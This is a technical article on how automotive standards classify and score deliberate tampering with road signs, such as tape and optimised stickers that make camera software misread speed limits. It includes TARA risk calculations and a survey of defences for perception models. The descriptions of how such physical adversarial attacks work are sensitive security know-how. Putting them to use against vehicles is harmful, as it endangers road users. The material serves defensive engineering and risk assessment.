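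In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared how nine standards and regulations treat the weaknesses of neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning. It lists robustness among a model's safety-related properties and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. In the August 2024 draft, an annex on development measures has headings for robust learning and for out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. For further guidance on particular properties, ISO refers readers to documents such as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks.

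Deliberate deception gets much less prominence. No clause or annex has adversarial inputs, attacks or cybersecurity in its heading. ISO's table of how the document relates to other publications on AI safety has five entries, and ISO/SAE 21434 is not one of them.

Whether "robustness" covers a sign that somebody has altered on purpose therefore depends largely on the maker. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends basing AI safety requirements partly on the definition of the input space, the range of inputs that the model should handle. A maker can derive a requirement to read signs with tape and stickers correctly if it includes them in that range, but will have no such requirement if it includes only clean and weathered signs.

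ISO/PAS 8800 also does not require the manufacturer to look for the hazard. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the analysis that produces the AI requirements may never cover an optimised sticker unless the cybersecurity team reports it.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is more direct. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it lists adversarial vulnerabilities among the problems of neural networks and requires safety claims to be rigorously justified. It uses a goal-based safety case, in which the maker sets a safety goal and argues with evidence that the vehicle meets it. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, supports this approach but calls for more fundamental change,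 including assurance based on data and a new kind of safety integrity level for AI.

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* describes ISO/TS 5083 as guidance on developing and validating Level 3 and 4 systems, including those with AI components. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems.

Both documents are mainly about vehicles that drive themselves. The maker of a Level 2 feature can borrow from them, and a safety case that explicitly addresses adversarial inputs would be useful at any level. But to find out which standard governs a lane-centring system, the maker has to consult the other four.

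### Five causes of one misreading

Suppose that a car reads a 35 mph sign as 85 on five occasions, each time for a different reason.

| What happened to the sign | Standard that fits best | Is this disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun faded it | ISO 21448 | Hardly |
| Snow covered part of it | ISO 21448 | Hardly |
| Someone sprayed graffiti with no thought of cars' cameras | ISO 21448 | A little, because the act was deliberate |
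| Someone applied tape as a prank | ISO/SAE 21434 if the target was the car, otherwise ISO 21448 | Yes, over intent |
| Someone applied an optimised sticker | ISO/SAE 21434 | Yes, over whether an attack must reach the electronics |

The faded sign is a clear example of a triggering condition because the camera works but the software cannot reliably read a worn number. If a neural network reads the sign, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies.

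Snow is similar, since ISO's table lists weather. ISO 21448 still covers the case if the maker's manual rules out using the feature in snow, because ISO treats switching on a system outside its specified conditions as misuse, and the standard covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

Someone who sprays graffiti on a sign alters it deliberately, but not in order to affect a car. ISO/SAE define an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario, which is a potential cause of harm to something the vehicle's security should protect. The person spraying the sign is not trying to realise such a scenario, so the graffiti is just part of the car's surroundings.

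The prank is harder to classify, but ISO/SAE 21434 still looks like the better fit. A teenager who tapes a sign to see whether a friend's car will speed up is acting deliberately and targeting the car's system, which fits the definition of an attack. ISO/SAE also describe cybersecurity analysis as exploring what adversaries "with malicious intent" might do, and curiosity isn't obviously malice. However, that phrase comes from a purely informational clause, and the definition itself doesn't require malice. If the teenager only wanted to amuse human drivers, the case is closer to the graffiti.

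One could also argue for keeping the prank under ISO 21448, because the standard's table includes foreseeable misuse "by other road participants". Since McAfee's test with a strip of tape in 2020, makers can hardly call such pranks unforeseeable. But ISO defines misuse as usage in a way the maker did not intend, and the prankster isn't using the car.

The optimised sticker is clearly intended to deceive the camera, but there is disagreement over whether doing so from outside the car is a cybersecurity matter.

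Graffiti, a prank and an attack can all leave the same mark on a sign, so engineers have to decide during development which causes to consider. Their choice affects how large the risk appears. Under ISO 21448, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO gives an example acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. A maker might test for this with long drives on ordinary roads.

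Such tests are poor at finding deliberate attacks. Suppose that one sign in 10,000 has graffiti that the car misreads, and one in 100 million has an optimised sticker. A test fleet would pass 10,000 of the graffitied signs for every optimised one, and would probably never encounter an optimised one. Under ISO/SAE 21434, risk depends instead on how easily someone could carry out the attack and how much damage it would do, so an attack that nobody has yet tried can still rate highly. This is appropriate because an attacker can choose the sign and the time.

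### Does a sticker fall between the standards?

A sticker on a road sign touches no electronic component. The sign belongs to the road authority, and ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover systems outside the vehicle. The camera's data is also accurate in a sense, because it correctly records the altered sign. A cybersecurity team could therefore conclude that nobody has attacked the car and that the problem is weak perception. In 2020, Mobileye's spokesperson similarly said that tricking the camera, as McAfee had done with tape, was not an attack. The team responsible for ISO 21448 could then point out that somebody altered the sign on purpose, and that its standard excludes cybersecurity threats. On this reading, there is a gap between the standards, and each team can send the problem back to the other.

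The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 support the opposite interpretation, because they do not require an attacker to touch the electronics or send them a signal. A weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and it becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. A sign reader that mistakes tape for part of a number has such a characteristic. The definition of cybersecurity includes protecting the vehicle's functions as well as its components, and reading signs is a function. Integrity is one of the properties to be protected, so a deliberately caused false reading can count as a security breach even though the hardware is untouched.

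Specialists already work this way. Wooderson and colleagues, who include a chief cybersecurity engineer at the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, list stickers on road signs among the security risks of AI. They note that attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle to influence its behaviour. Pavlitska and colleagues analyse the same kind of threat in both a HARA and a TARA, for perception software in a vehicle at Level 3 or above. In the HARA, the hazard is a crafted input that causes a wrong classification, and the resulting safety goal is robustness against manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. In the TARA, the asset is the integrity of the sensor data, and the threat is an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene.

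That choice of asset is open to question. Its security goal is to prevent anyone from injecting or modifying sensor data. This fits a laser that adds false echoes to a lidar well, but a sticker changes the scene, and the sensor data still records that scene accurately. A second asset in the same analysis, the outputs of perception, suits a sticker better because the sticker makes those outputs wrong. Pavlitska and colleagues use this second asset for a sticker on a vehicle that makes the software register the road as empty.

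The text better supports the second reading. The standard excludes external systems, for which ISO/SAE give back-end servers as an example, so a carmaker doesn't have to secure the road sign. But that exclusion doesn't entitle the carmaker to ignore how its own software responds to the sign. A company that leaves altered signs out of its TARA is therefore probably reading the standard too narrowly, though it could defend its choice.

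Even on this reading, neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor ISO/PAS 8800 gives a figure for how many altered signs a system may misread. ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no specific technology or solution. In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

Cooperation between the teams also depends on the company. ISO/SAE 21434 requires an organisation to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and set up ways to share information with them, such as details of threats and hazards. Its examples are information technology security, functional safety and privacy. They don't include the safety of the intended functionality, the discipline of ISO 21448, although that team is most likely to know which markings confuse the camera. A company can add this discipline, and should do so for sign recognition.

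### The revisions under way

ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are being revised or prepared for revision, and the plans for ISO/SAE 21434 are the most detailed. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, presented them on 9 December 2025 in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. The second edition will keep the scope and structure of the first. It will still exclude external systems, but it will clarify how they relate to the vehicle and refer readers to the standards that apply to them. Krzeszewski expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the second edition is unlikely to appear before 2029.

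The group also plans more guidance on carrying out a TARA in different situations, with at least two worked examples so that no single one looks like a blueprint. An example dealing with an altered sign could settle much of the dispute without changing the scope. Manipulated sensor inputs are not among the themes that Krzeszewski listed.

Work on the second edition had to wait for two companion documents. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 covers cybersecurity assurance levels and attack feasibility targets. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in the first quarter of 2026. ISO/SAE TR 8477, on cybersecurity testing and validation, was at an earlier stage, and the working group intends to merge it into the second edition.

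ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025, and work on a draft began on 3 July 2026. ISO's registered scope for the new edition repeats both exclusions, cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, word for word. The scope could change before publication, but so far there is no sign that ISO plans to cover deliberate deception in this standard.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision too, on 10 February 2026. It is also preparing a series of full standards under the number 8800, titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The register gives 7 October 2026 as the date for the first part, which will set out definitions and concepts. The series is to address undesired safety-related behaviour "due to AI errors", a phrase that could include deliberately provoked errors as well as unintended ones.

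## Rating the risk with ISO/SAE 21434

A company that treats altered signs as a cybersecurity matter has to rate the risk they pose in a TARA, which gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5. The value is easy to calculate but depends heavily on what the engineers assume about the attacker.

### The steps of a TARA

Engineers first define the item, which ISO/SAE describe as the component or components that implement a function at the vehicle level. For a car that adopts speed limits from road signs, the item might include the camera, the recognition software, the display and the cruise control.

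They then identify the assets, meaning the things worth protecting, and the properties of each that an attacker could compromise. Here the main asset is the speed limit that the recognition software passes on, and the property at risk is its integrity.

A damage scenario is a harmful consequence for a road user, such as a crash after a car on cruise control accelerates towards 85 mph on a 35 mph road. A threat scenario is a possible cause of that harm, such as someone making the system register a false speed limit. An attack path is the series of actions that person would take, such as walking up to the sign at night and putting tape on the number.

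The engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts of each damage scenario separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety scale corresponds to the one in ISO 26262, according to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022).

They also rate the feasibility of each attack path, from very low to high. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of using the highest rating among them (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). A manufacturer that makes its camera resist computed stickers but not tape therefore does not lower the rating for false speed limits.

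ISO/SAE leave open how to combine impact with feasibility, and offer a matrix and a formula as examples. Berdich and Groza, in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, use the formula:

R = 1 + I × F

The impact I is 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. The feasibility F takes the same four values, from 0 for very low to 2 for high. A severe impact with high feasibility gives the maximum risk of 5.

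Finally, the company decides how to treat the risk. It could avoid the risk by no longer letting the camera set the cruise control's speed, or reduce it by checking each reading against a map. It could also share the risk, for instance with an insurer, or retain it. If the company shares the risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records its reasons in a cybersecurity claim.

### Scoring how easy an attack is

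ISO/SAE give three example methods for rating feasibility. The attack-potential method is the most detailed and adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou list the point values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
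| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) gives the same thresholds and the same points for expertise and equipment.

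Elapsed time includes finding the weakness as well as exploiting it. Knowledge of the item refers to how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The window of opportunity is how freely the attacker can access the target.

The steps on the scale are uneven. An attack that takes six months scores 13 points more than one that takes a month, and its time score alone rules out a high rating.

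The other two methods are cruder. One looks only at the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the target, and rates a network attack high and a physical one very low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is widely used for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether it needs a user's involvement. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however well the manufacturer has protected the component.

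Breier and Hou focus on attacks on a car's electronics and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. It is unclear whether taping a sign counts as physical access, since the attacker touches the sign but not the car. A team that decides it does will rate the attack's feasibility very low, which limits the risk to at most 2 under the standard's example matrix. Breier and Hou say that companies commonly act only on risks of 3 or more, so this team would do nothing about the tape.

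### The tape and the sticker in numbers

Under the attack-potential method, the taped speed limit sign and Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers could score as follows. The tape scores are illustrative, and the sticker scores come from Kühr and colleagues, who rated 35 published attacks on cameras and their software.

| Factor | Copying the tape | Discovering the tape | Optimised sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
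| Elapsed time | 0 | 19 | Left out |
| Specialist expertise | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 26 | 20 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | Low |

Anyone who has read about McAfee's test can copy it in minutes with household tape. McAfee's researchers needed part of an 18-month project to discover that the tape worked. The attack therefore scores 1 if engineers assume the attacker is copying it, and 26 if they assume the attacker has to discover it.

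Smart card evaluators avoid this problem by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. Breier and Hou recommend rating the attacker who repeats a method someone else discovered, because cars stay in service for well over a decade and methods become public in that time. This is clearly right for the tape, as McAfee published its result in 2020.

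The sticker's 20 points come mostly from expertise and knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the model they attacked, and Kühr and colleagues treat such access as strictly confidential knowledge. Kühr and colleagues left elapsed time out of their ratings because they thought it lost its meaning for attacks that exploit hardware characteristics, as most attacks in their survey do. They kept the usual thresholds, so their ratings make attacks look easier than the full method would.

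The sticker is also only one point away from a medium rating. Kühr and colleagues score the window of opportunity by the distance at which researchers tested an attack, and they list the sticker attack at less than 10 metres. But Eykholt and colleagues began filming about 250 feet (76 metres) away. That distance would score 0 instead of 1, lowering the total to 19.

The tape attack is much easier than the sticker attack, but it may achieve less. Tape affects the car only when cruise control is on, and the driver can feel the car accelerate. A computed sticker can be designed to cause a particular error, such as making the system miss a stop sign. If the engineers rate the tape's impact as moderate because the driver will probably brake, its risk is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Kühr and colleagues' results imply a major impact for the sticker, so its risk is 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. A company that acts on risks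 of 3 or more would address the tape but not the sticker.

That order of priority is reasonable because far more people can use tape than can compute a sticker, but it depends on the impact ratings. If the engineers rate a hidden stop sign as severe, the sticker's risk is also 3. If they don't count on the driver to brake, the tape's impact could be severe too, which would make its risk 5.

### What a supervising driver changes

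The HARA in ISO 26262 explicitly takes the driver into account. It rates each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). The result is either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or no ASIL. The standard sets this out in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

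Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and C3 if fewer than 90% could. A failure that could kill (S3), in a situation that occurs on almost every drive (E4), is rated ASIL D if controllability is C3 but ASIL B if it is C1. Relying on the driver can therefore lower the requirement by two levels.

With the taped sign, a driver watching the road notices the acceleration and brakes, so C1 looks plausible. A driver used to letting the car control its speed may react late. An attacker can also choose a sign just before a sharp bend, where there is little time to react. Engineers who estimate controllability from ordinary driving will miss this risk, because accidental failures don't tend to happen where they do the most harm.

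A TARA has no separate rating for controllability. Engineers who want to account for the driver's ability to avoid harm have to lower the impact rating, as in the tape example, and someone who reads only the final risk value can't tell they did.

Exposure is even harder to apply to a deliberate act. In ISO 26262, it describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous. E1 covers situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, and E4 those that arise on almost every drive. For the taped sign, the situation could be passing a speed limit sign with cruise control on, which is very common, or passing a sign that somebody has altered, which is very rare. With S3 and C3, the first reading gives ASIL D and the second gives ASIL A.

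Rating exposure by how often a car passes any sign is closer to the standard's meaning, since exposure concerns the driving situation and not the likelihood of the failure. Even then, the rating makes little sense for an attack. A rare situation lowers the risk from an ordinary failure because the two seldom coincide, but an attacker can wait for the situation or go where it occurs.

### Running both analyses together

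Pavlitska and colleagues apply their HARA and TARA to the same item, a neural-network module that takes in camera images and passes a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene to the planning software. They then examine five limitations of neural networks: weak generalisation, heavy computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each limitation, they identify a hazard for the HARA and one or more threats for the TARA. The HARA leads to an ASIL and a safety goal, and the TARA leads to a risk level and a decision on how to treat the risk.

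This is useful because the same weakness can appear in both analyses but matter more in one than in the other. The researchers consider implausible outputs a fairly minor safety problem but a more serious security problem, because an attacker could insert nonsensical objects that still mislead the system.

The TARA rates both the crafted object in the scene and the sticker that hides a vehicle as high risk. Feasibility is medium for both, because the object requires physical access and the sticker requires the attacker to get close. The sticker's impact is high because it could cause a crash. The proposed treatment for the object is robust training and detection. For the sticker, it is physical robustness and adversarial training, in which the network learns from manipulated examples.

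Pavlitska and colleagues rate feasibility as low, medium or high instead of using the standard's four levels, and they do not score the five factors. They rate attacks that need physical access as medium feasibility, while the attack-vector method rates them very low. Kühr and colleagues, who did score most of the factors, rated the feasibility of an attack with a similar sticker as low.

Their HARA rates crafted inputs C3, the worst controllability rating, because a vehicle at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. That reasoning does not apply to driver assistance, where the driver is supposed to be watching. The analysis is also inconsistent about whether there is a driver, since it rates false obstacles C2 because a driver might regain control.

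The researchers say the main limitation of their work is that the ratings are their own judgement. They suggest later work could use incident data or the views of several experts. Their analysis helps find places where safety and security overlap, but it provides no independent evidence of how large the risks are.

### A TARA for automatic emergency braking

Berdich and Groza worked through a TARA for automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver does not react to an obstacle. Their item includes the camera, the radar, the control units and the internal networks that connect them. The assets are the messages that carry five signals: the braking request, the throttle, the distance to the object ahead, the relative speed and the car's own speed.

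For each signal, the analysis considers a false message and a missing one. It rates false messages as severe because the car might not brake for a pedestrian. It rates missing messages as only moderate because the car can warn the driver that the function has failed, and the driver can still brake. That reasoning is about controllability, although it is used here to rate impact.

To support these ratings, they simulated a test from the European safety programme Euro NCAP in which a child walks out from behind parked cars. When an attacker replaced some braking requests with random values, the car hit the child at 44 to 57 km/h, depending on how many requests the attacker replaced. Random values for the distance led to collisions at 34 to 46 km/h. False distances chosen to stay below the threshold of a simple detector caused no collision.

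Berdich and Groza rated the feasibility of accessing the messages through the car's diagnostic port or cellular connection as high, through a USB port as medium, and through added unauthorised hardware as low. For false braking requests, the risk values are 5 for the diagnostic port and cellular connection, 4 for the USB port and 3 for added hardware. They give brief reasons for the feasibility ratings but not the scores for the five factors.

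They chose to reduce every risk. They considered sharing the risk with an insurer unacceptable when people could die, and they ruled out retaining it. Avoiding the risk would mean removing a function that saves lives. Their requirements include checks for implausible changes in the signals and cryptographic authentication, which lets a control unit verify who sent a message.

Berdich and Groza only briefly mention tampering with the road scene. They rate the feasibility of manipulating what the sensors pick up as at least medium, and they link it to two scenarios in which speed data is missing. Those scenarios have a moderate impact, so the formula gives a risk of 2.5. But the manipulations they cite, of signs, traffic lights, lanes and distances, mostly produce false data rather than missing data. They rate the impact of a false distance as severe, which would make the risk 4.

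Authentication would not help here, because the message really does come from the camera, even when tampering has made its content wrong. An engineer who adapts this TARA to cover tampering should therefore treat the output of perception as an asset with its own requirements, as Pavlitska and colleagues do.

### What a feasibility rating leaves out

ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as the ease of "successfully carrying out" the actions in an attack path, but none of the five factors measures how likely the attack is to succeed. This matters most for transfer attacks. If an expert spends up to a month designing a sticker on a public detector, the attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for the window of opportunity. The total of 11 rates as high feasibility. Yet when Wang and colleagues tried such stickers on production cars, only 2 of 30 combinations worked.

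Engineers can account for this in the score for elapsed time. If the attacker would need up to six months of trials to find a sticker that works on the car, that score rises to 17 and the total to 24, which means low attack feasibility. But both successes were on one car. A total of 11 is more accurate for that car's manufacturer, and no manufacturer can know which total fits its own car without testing it.

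Under Breier and Hou's rule for attacks on electronics, engineers give a component no credit for resisting an attack until they have evidence that it does. The same rule would suit attacks on signs, where it would mean starting with 11 points and moving to 24 only after tests on the car in question. But a company might do a lot of testing for little benefit. Breier and Hou checked their method against ten published attacks, all successful, and acknowledge that such a sample can't show whether the method is too strict.

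Feasibility also doesn't measure how often attacks happen. Berdich and Groza wrote that attacks on vehicles had so far been demonstrations. An engineer used to accident statistics could fairly object that a TARA may rank an attack that nobody carries out above a fault that occurs every week.

The usual reply is that data on attackers is scarce and quickly goes out of date. If a car speeds up after passing a taped sign, its records may show only that the camera read 85, and nobody will know about the tape without inspecting the sign. Statistics help only a little. If N car-years pass without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N per car per year, so a million car-years without one would suggest a rate below three in a million. But that assumes the rate is constant, and a popular video could change it within a week by changing people's behaviour.

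This is a good reason to use feasibility when deciding which attacks to design against. Feasibility is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because an attack with a high rating could happen thousands of times a year or not at all.

The ratings are also hard to compare between companies. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) draws on experience of industry projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. It reports that the standard leaves the choice of method to each company, that most companies use their own adaptations, and that inconsistent evaluation is a common problem. Industry critics cited by Breier and Hou say the window of opportunity is especially troublesome because analysts understand it in very different ways. For a taped sign, it could refer to how easily someone can reach the sign or to how often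 a vulnerable car drives past.

A single score may not be enough to rate the risk of attacks on machine-learning models. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure this risk in autonomous vehicles and concluded that one value could not represent the attacker's effort. They use four values instead, which engineers have to interpret individually.

A rating can also become outdated. Grimm and colleagues note that ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a TARA in the concept phase but is not explicit about how to update the results. A team might reasonably have given the tape a very low rating before McAfee published its findings, but that rating would have been wrong as soon as they were published.

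### What ISO/SAE PAS 8475 would add

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, the companion document on cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, has taken longer than planned. The German standards body DIN lists it as a draft dated July 2026 in its catalogue entry *Road vehicles* (2026). Breier and Hou described it as under publication in October.

An assurance level sets how thoroughly engineers carry out their cybersecurity work. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) explains that each cybersecurity goal has a level based on the impact and the attack vector. The requirements derived from that goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. A higher level can mean more kinds of test or a more independent review. Wooderson proposes that level 1 require no cybersecurity assessment,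 level 2 an assessment by somebody outside the team, and level 3 an assessment by somebody outside the department.

Assurance levels could have the same problem with physical attacks. ISO/SAE 21434's example table for choosing a level assigns physical attacks level 1 if the impact is moderate or major and level 2 if it is severe, the lowest levels it gives for those impacts. If a team classifies the taped sign as a physical attack with a major impact, Wooderson's proposal would not require an assessment.

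Targeted attack feasibility looks more useful for tampering. It is the feasibility rating an attack should have once protective measures are in place. A carmaker can use it to tell a supplier how strong those measures need to be. For example, the carmaker could require a rating of low or very low for causing a false speed limit with tape.

Copying the known tape attack scores 1 point, and a low feasibility rating starts at 20. The 19-point gap equals the score for an attack that takes more than six months. To meet the target on time alone, the supplier would have to show that a layperson with ordinary tape would need more than six months to find a marking that deceives the camera. Independent testers could try to disprove that claim, which they cannot do with a general promise of robustness. In December 2025, however, Wooderson expected targeted attack feasibility to appear only in an informative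 annex, so a carmaker that wanted such a target would have to write it into the supplier's contract.

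## Choosing defences for perception

A supplier may promise a carmaker that tape on a sign will not easily cause a false speed limit reading. To keep that promise, the supplier can train the perception model to resist such tampering. It can also screen each image before the model processes it, or check the model's output against other information. The carmaker can limit what the car does with a false reading.

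Most published defences act on the model or the image, and their success rates depend heavily on the attack. Researchers often test a defence with stickers designed to fool an undefended model. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, is harder to resist. It is also the better test for a car, because anyone can buy the car and study it for years.

A defence must also be practical to run in a car. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, score 30 defences on speed, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and computing requirements. A method that takes several seconds per image is too slow for a moving car, however accurate it is.

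### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacked images. Yan and Yin give the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the attacker's formula. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the permitted change to an image that most increases the model's error. The outer minimum represents the developer's search for weights that keep this worst-case error low on average. In practice, a training program changes each image in a batch to increase the model's error, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images, and moves on to the next batch. This takes extra computing during development, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained without it and needs no new hardware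 in the car.

The model learns to resist the kinds of change that the developers included in its training. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained on stop signs with adversarial patches. Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the sign from this detector in 15.3% of images, compared with 70.1% for an undefended detector. But patches on cars still worked in 50% to 61% of images, and patches on people worked about as well as with no defence. The researchers had designed all these patches for the undefended detector, so patches designed for the trained one might work better, even on stop signs.

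*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a test that more closely resembles the taped speed limit sign. Its method uses a vision-language model to help train small sign classifiers. The researchers attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the specially trained versions in 12. The improvement is clear, but the test was very small, a quarter of the readings were still wrong, and the researchers left adaptive attacks to future work.

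### Certified defences

Adversarial training can't rule out that a better attack would succeed, but a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's output.

One such method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label that the model gives most often. Suppose that this label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has at most p_B. As Yan and Yin explain, the answer then cannot change while the size of the attacker's change stays below:

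R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.2, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts each of their three colour values by 0.5 produces a change of about 17. Smoothing therefore suits faint changes across a whole picture much better than stickers.

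Masking is designed for stickers. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, covers one square of the image, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The squares overlap enough that at least one of them must cover the whole sticker, wherever it is.

The guarantee comes from using the masks in pairs. It applies when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If somebody then adds a sticker, the mask that hides it leaves the same picture as it would on the clean image, so the label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. Another mask may leave the sticker visible and lead to a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the sticker corrects it. When the labels from the first masks disagree, the software looks for a minority label that stays the same under every second mask, and keeps the majority label if it finds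 none. Only the correct label can pass this test, so the software chooses it whether it is in the minority or the majority.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied this to German road signs, using 36 masks and a square sticker covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained classifiers, they could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. A mask big enough to hide a sticker can also hide the number on a sign, which makes signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the smaller classifier, they could certify none of the 651 speed limit images.

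They then trained the classifiers on images with pairs of masks, which raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%. In a test with digital stickers, the better classifier was right 85.7% of the time with this training and the masking defence. With normal training, the defence lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. The stickers were designed for the undefended classifiers, but the certified shares hold against any sticker within the limits, including one designed to beat the defence.

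Those limits are narrow enough that two separate strips of tape, or one larger sticker, can fall outside the guarantee. Saxena and colleagues do not report how many speed limit signs they could certify after the new training, and no training can recover a number that the masks hide completely. Certification also requires the correct label, so engineers can do it only in advance, on test images. A car on the road cannot tell whether the guarantee would cover the sign ahead.

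Masking needs no extra sensor, but it needs more computing power. The classifier must run 36 times per image when the labels agree and up to 666 times when they don't. Whole road scenes require even more computation. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a certified defence called ObjectSeeker took almost 97 times as long as the undefended detector.

### Screening images for patches

Software can also search the image for suspicious regions and smooth, cover or repaint them before the detector runs. Some methods look for sharp or irregular texture. Others use a network trained to recognise adversarial patches, or one trained on clean images that flags whatever doesn't fit.

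*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. The task was detecting people, not signs. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision (a score out of 100 for finding and locating objects) was 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD scored almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 400 metres.

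Adaptive attacks changed the ranking. PAD remained fairly robust, but NutNet was easier to bypass than a slower method with a much lower score. An adaptive attack also easily defeated SAC, the fastest of the 11 defences. In tests with printed patches, PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image. No defence in the comparison was at once fast, accurate and hard to bypass.

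Defences also struggle with patches that look like ordinary pictures. SAC gave practically no benefit against one such type, although these patches also did less damage even without a defence. Zheng and colleagues found that the problem was how little the patches resembled those used to train the defences. Retraining on a wider variety of patches improved results by 15 points on average. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) found a similar failure in a driving simulator, where two retrained patch detectors removed noisy patterns perfectly but missed one that blended in with the surroundings.

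Texture-based filters are probably a poor defence against a taped sign, because plain tape has no unusual texture. Wu and colleagues tested a smooth version of a stop-sign patch, which hid the sign from an undefended detector in 37.5% of images. The rate rose to 41.4% with one texture-based filter and 48.3% with another.

### Changing the detector from frame to frame

An attacker usually needs a fixed model to design a sticker for. Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, avoids using one by randomly generating ten new detectors for each frame. Each has slightly different weights and shuffles small blocks of pixels differently, so a sticker that fools one may not fool the rest. When their outputs for a possible object differ strongly, the software treats this as a sign of a likely attack and keeps the detection.

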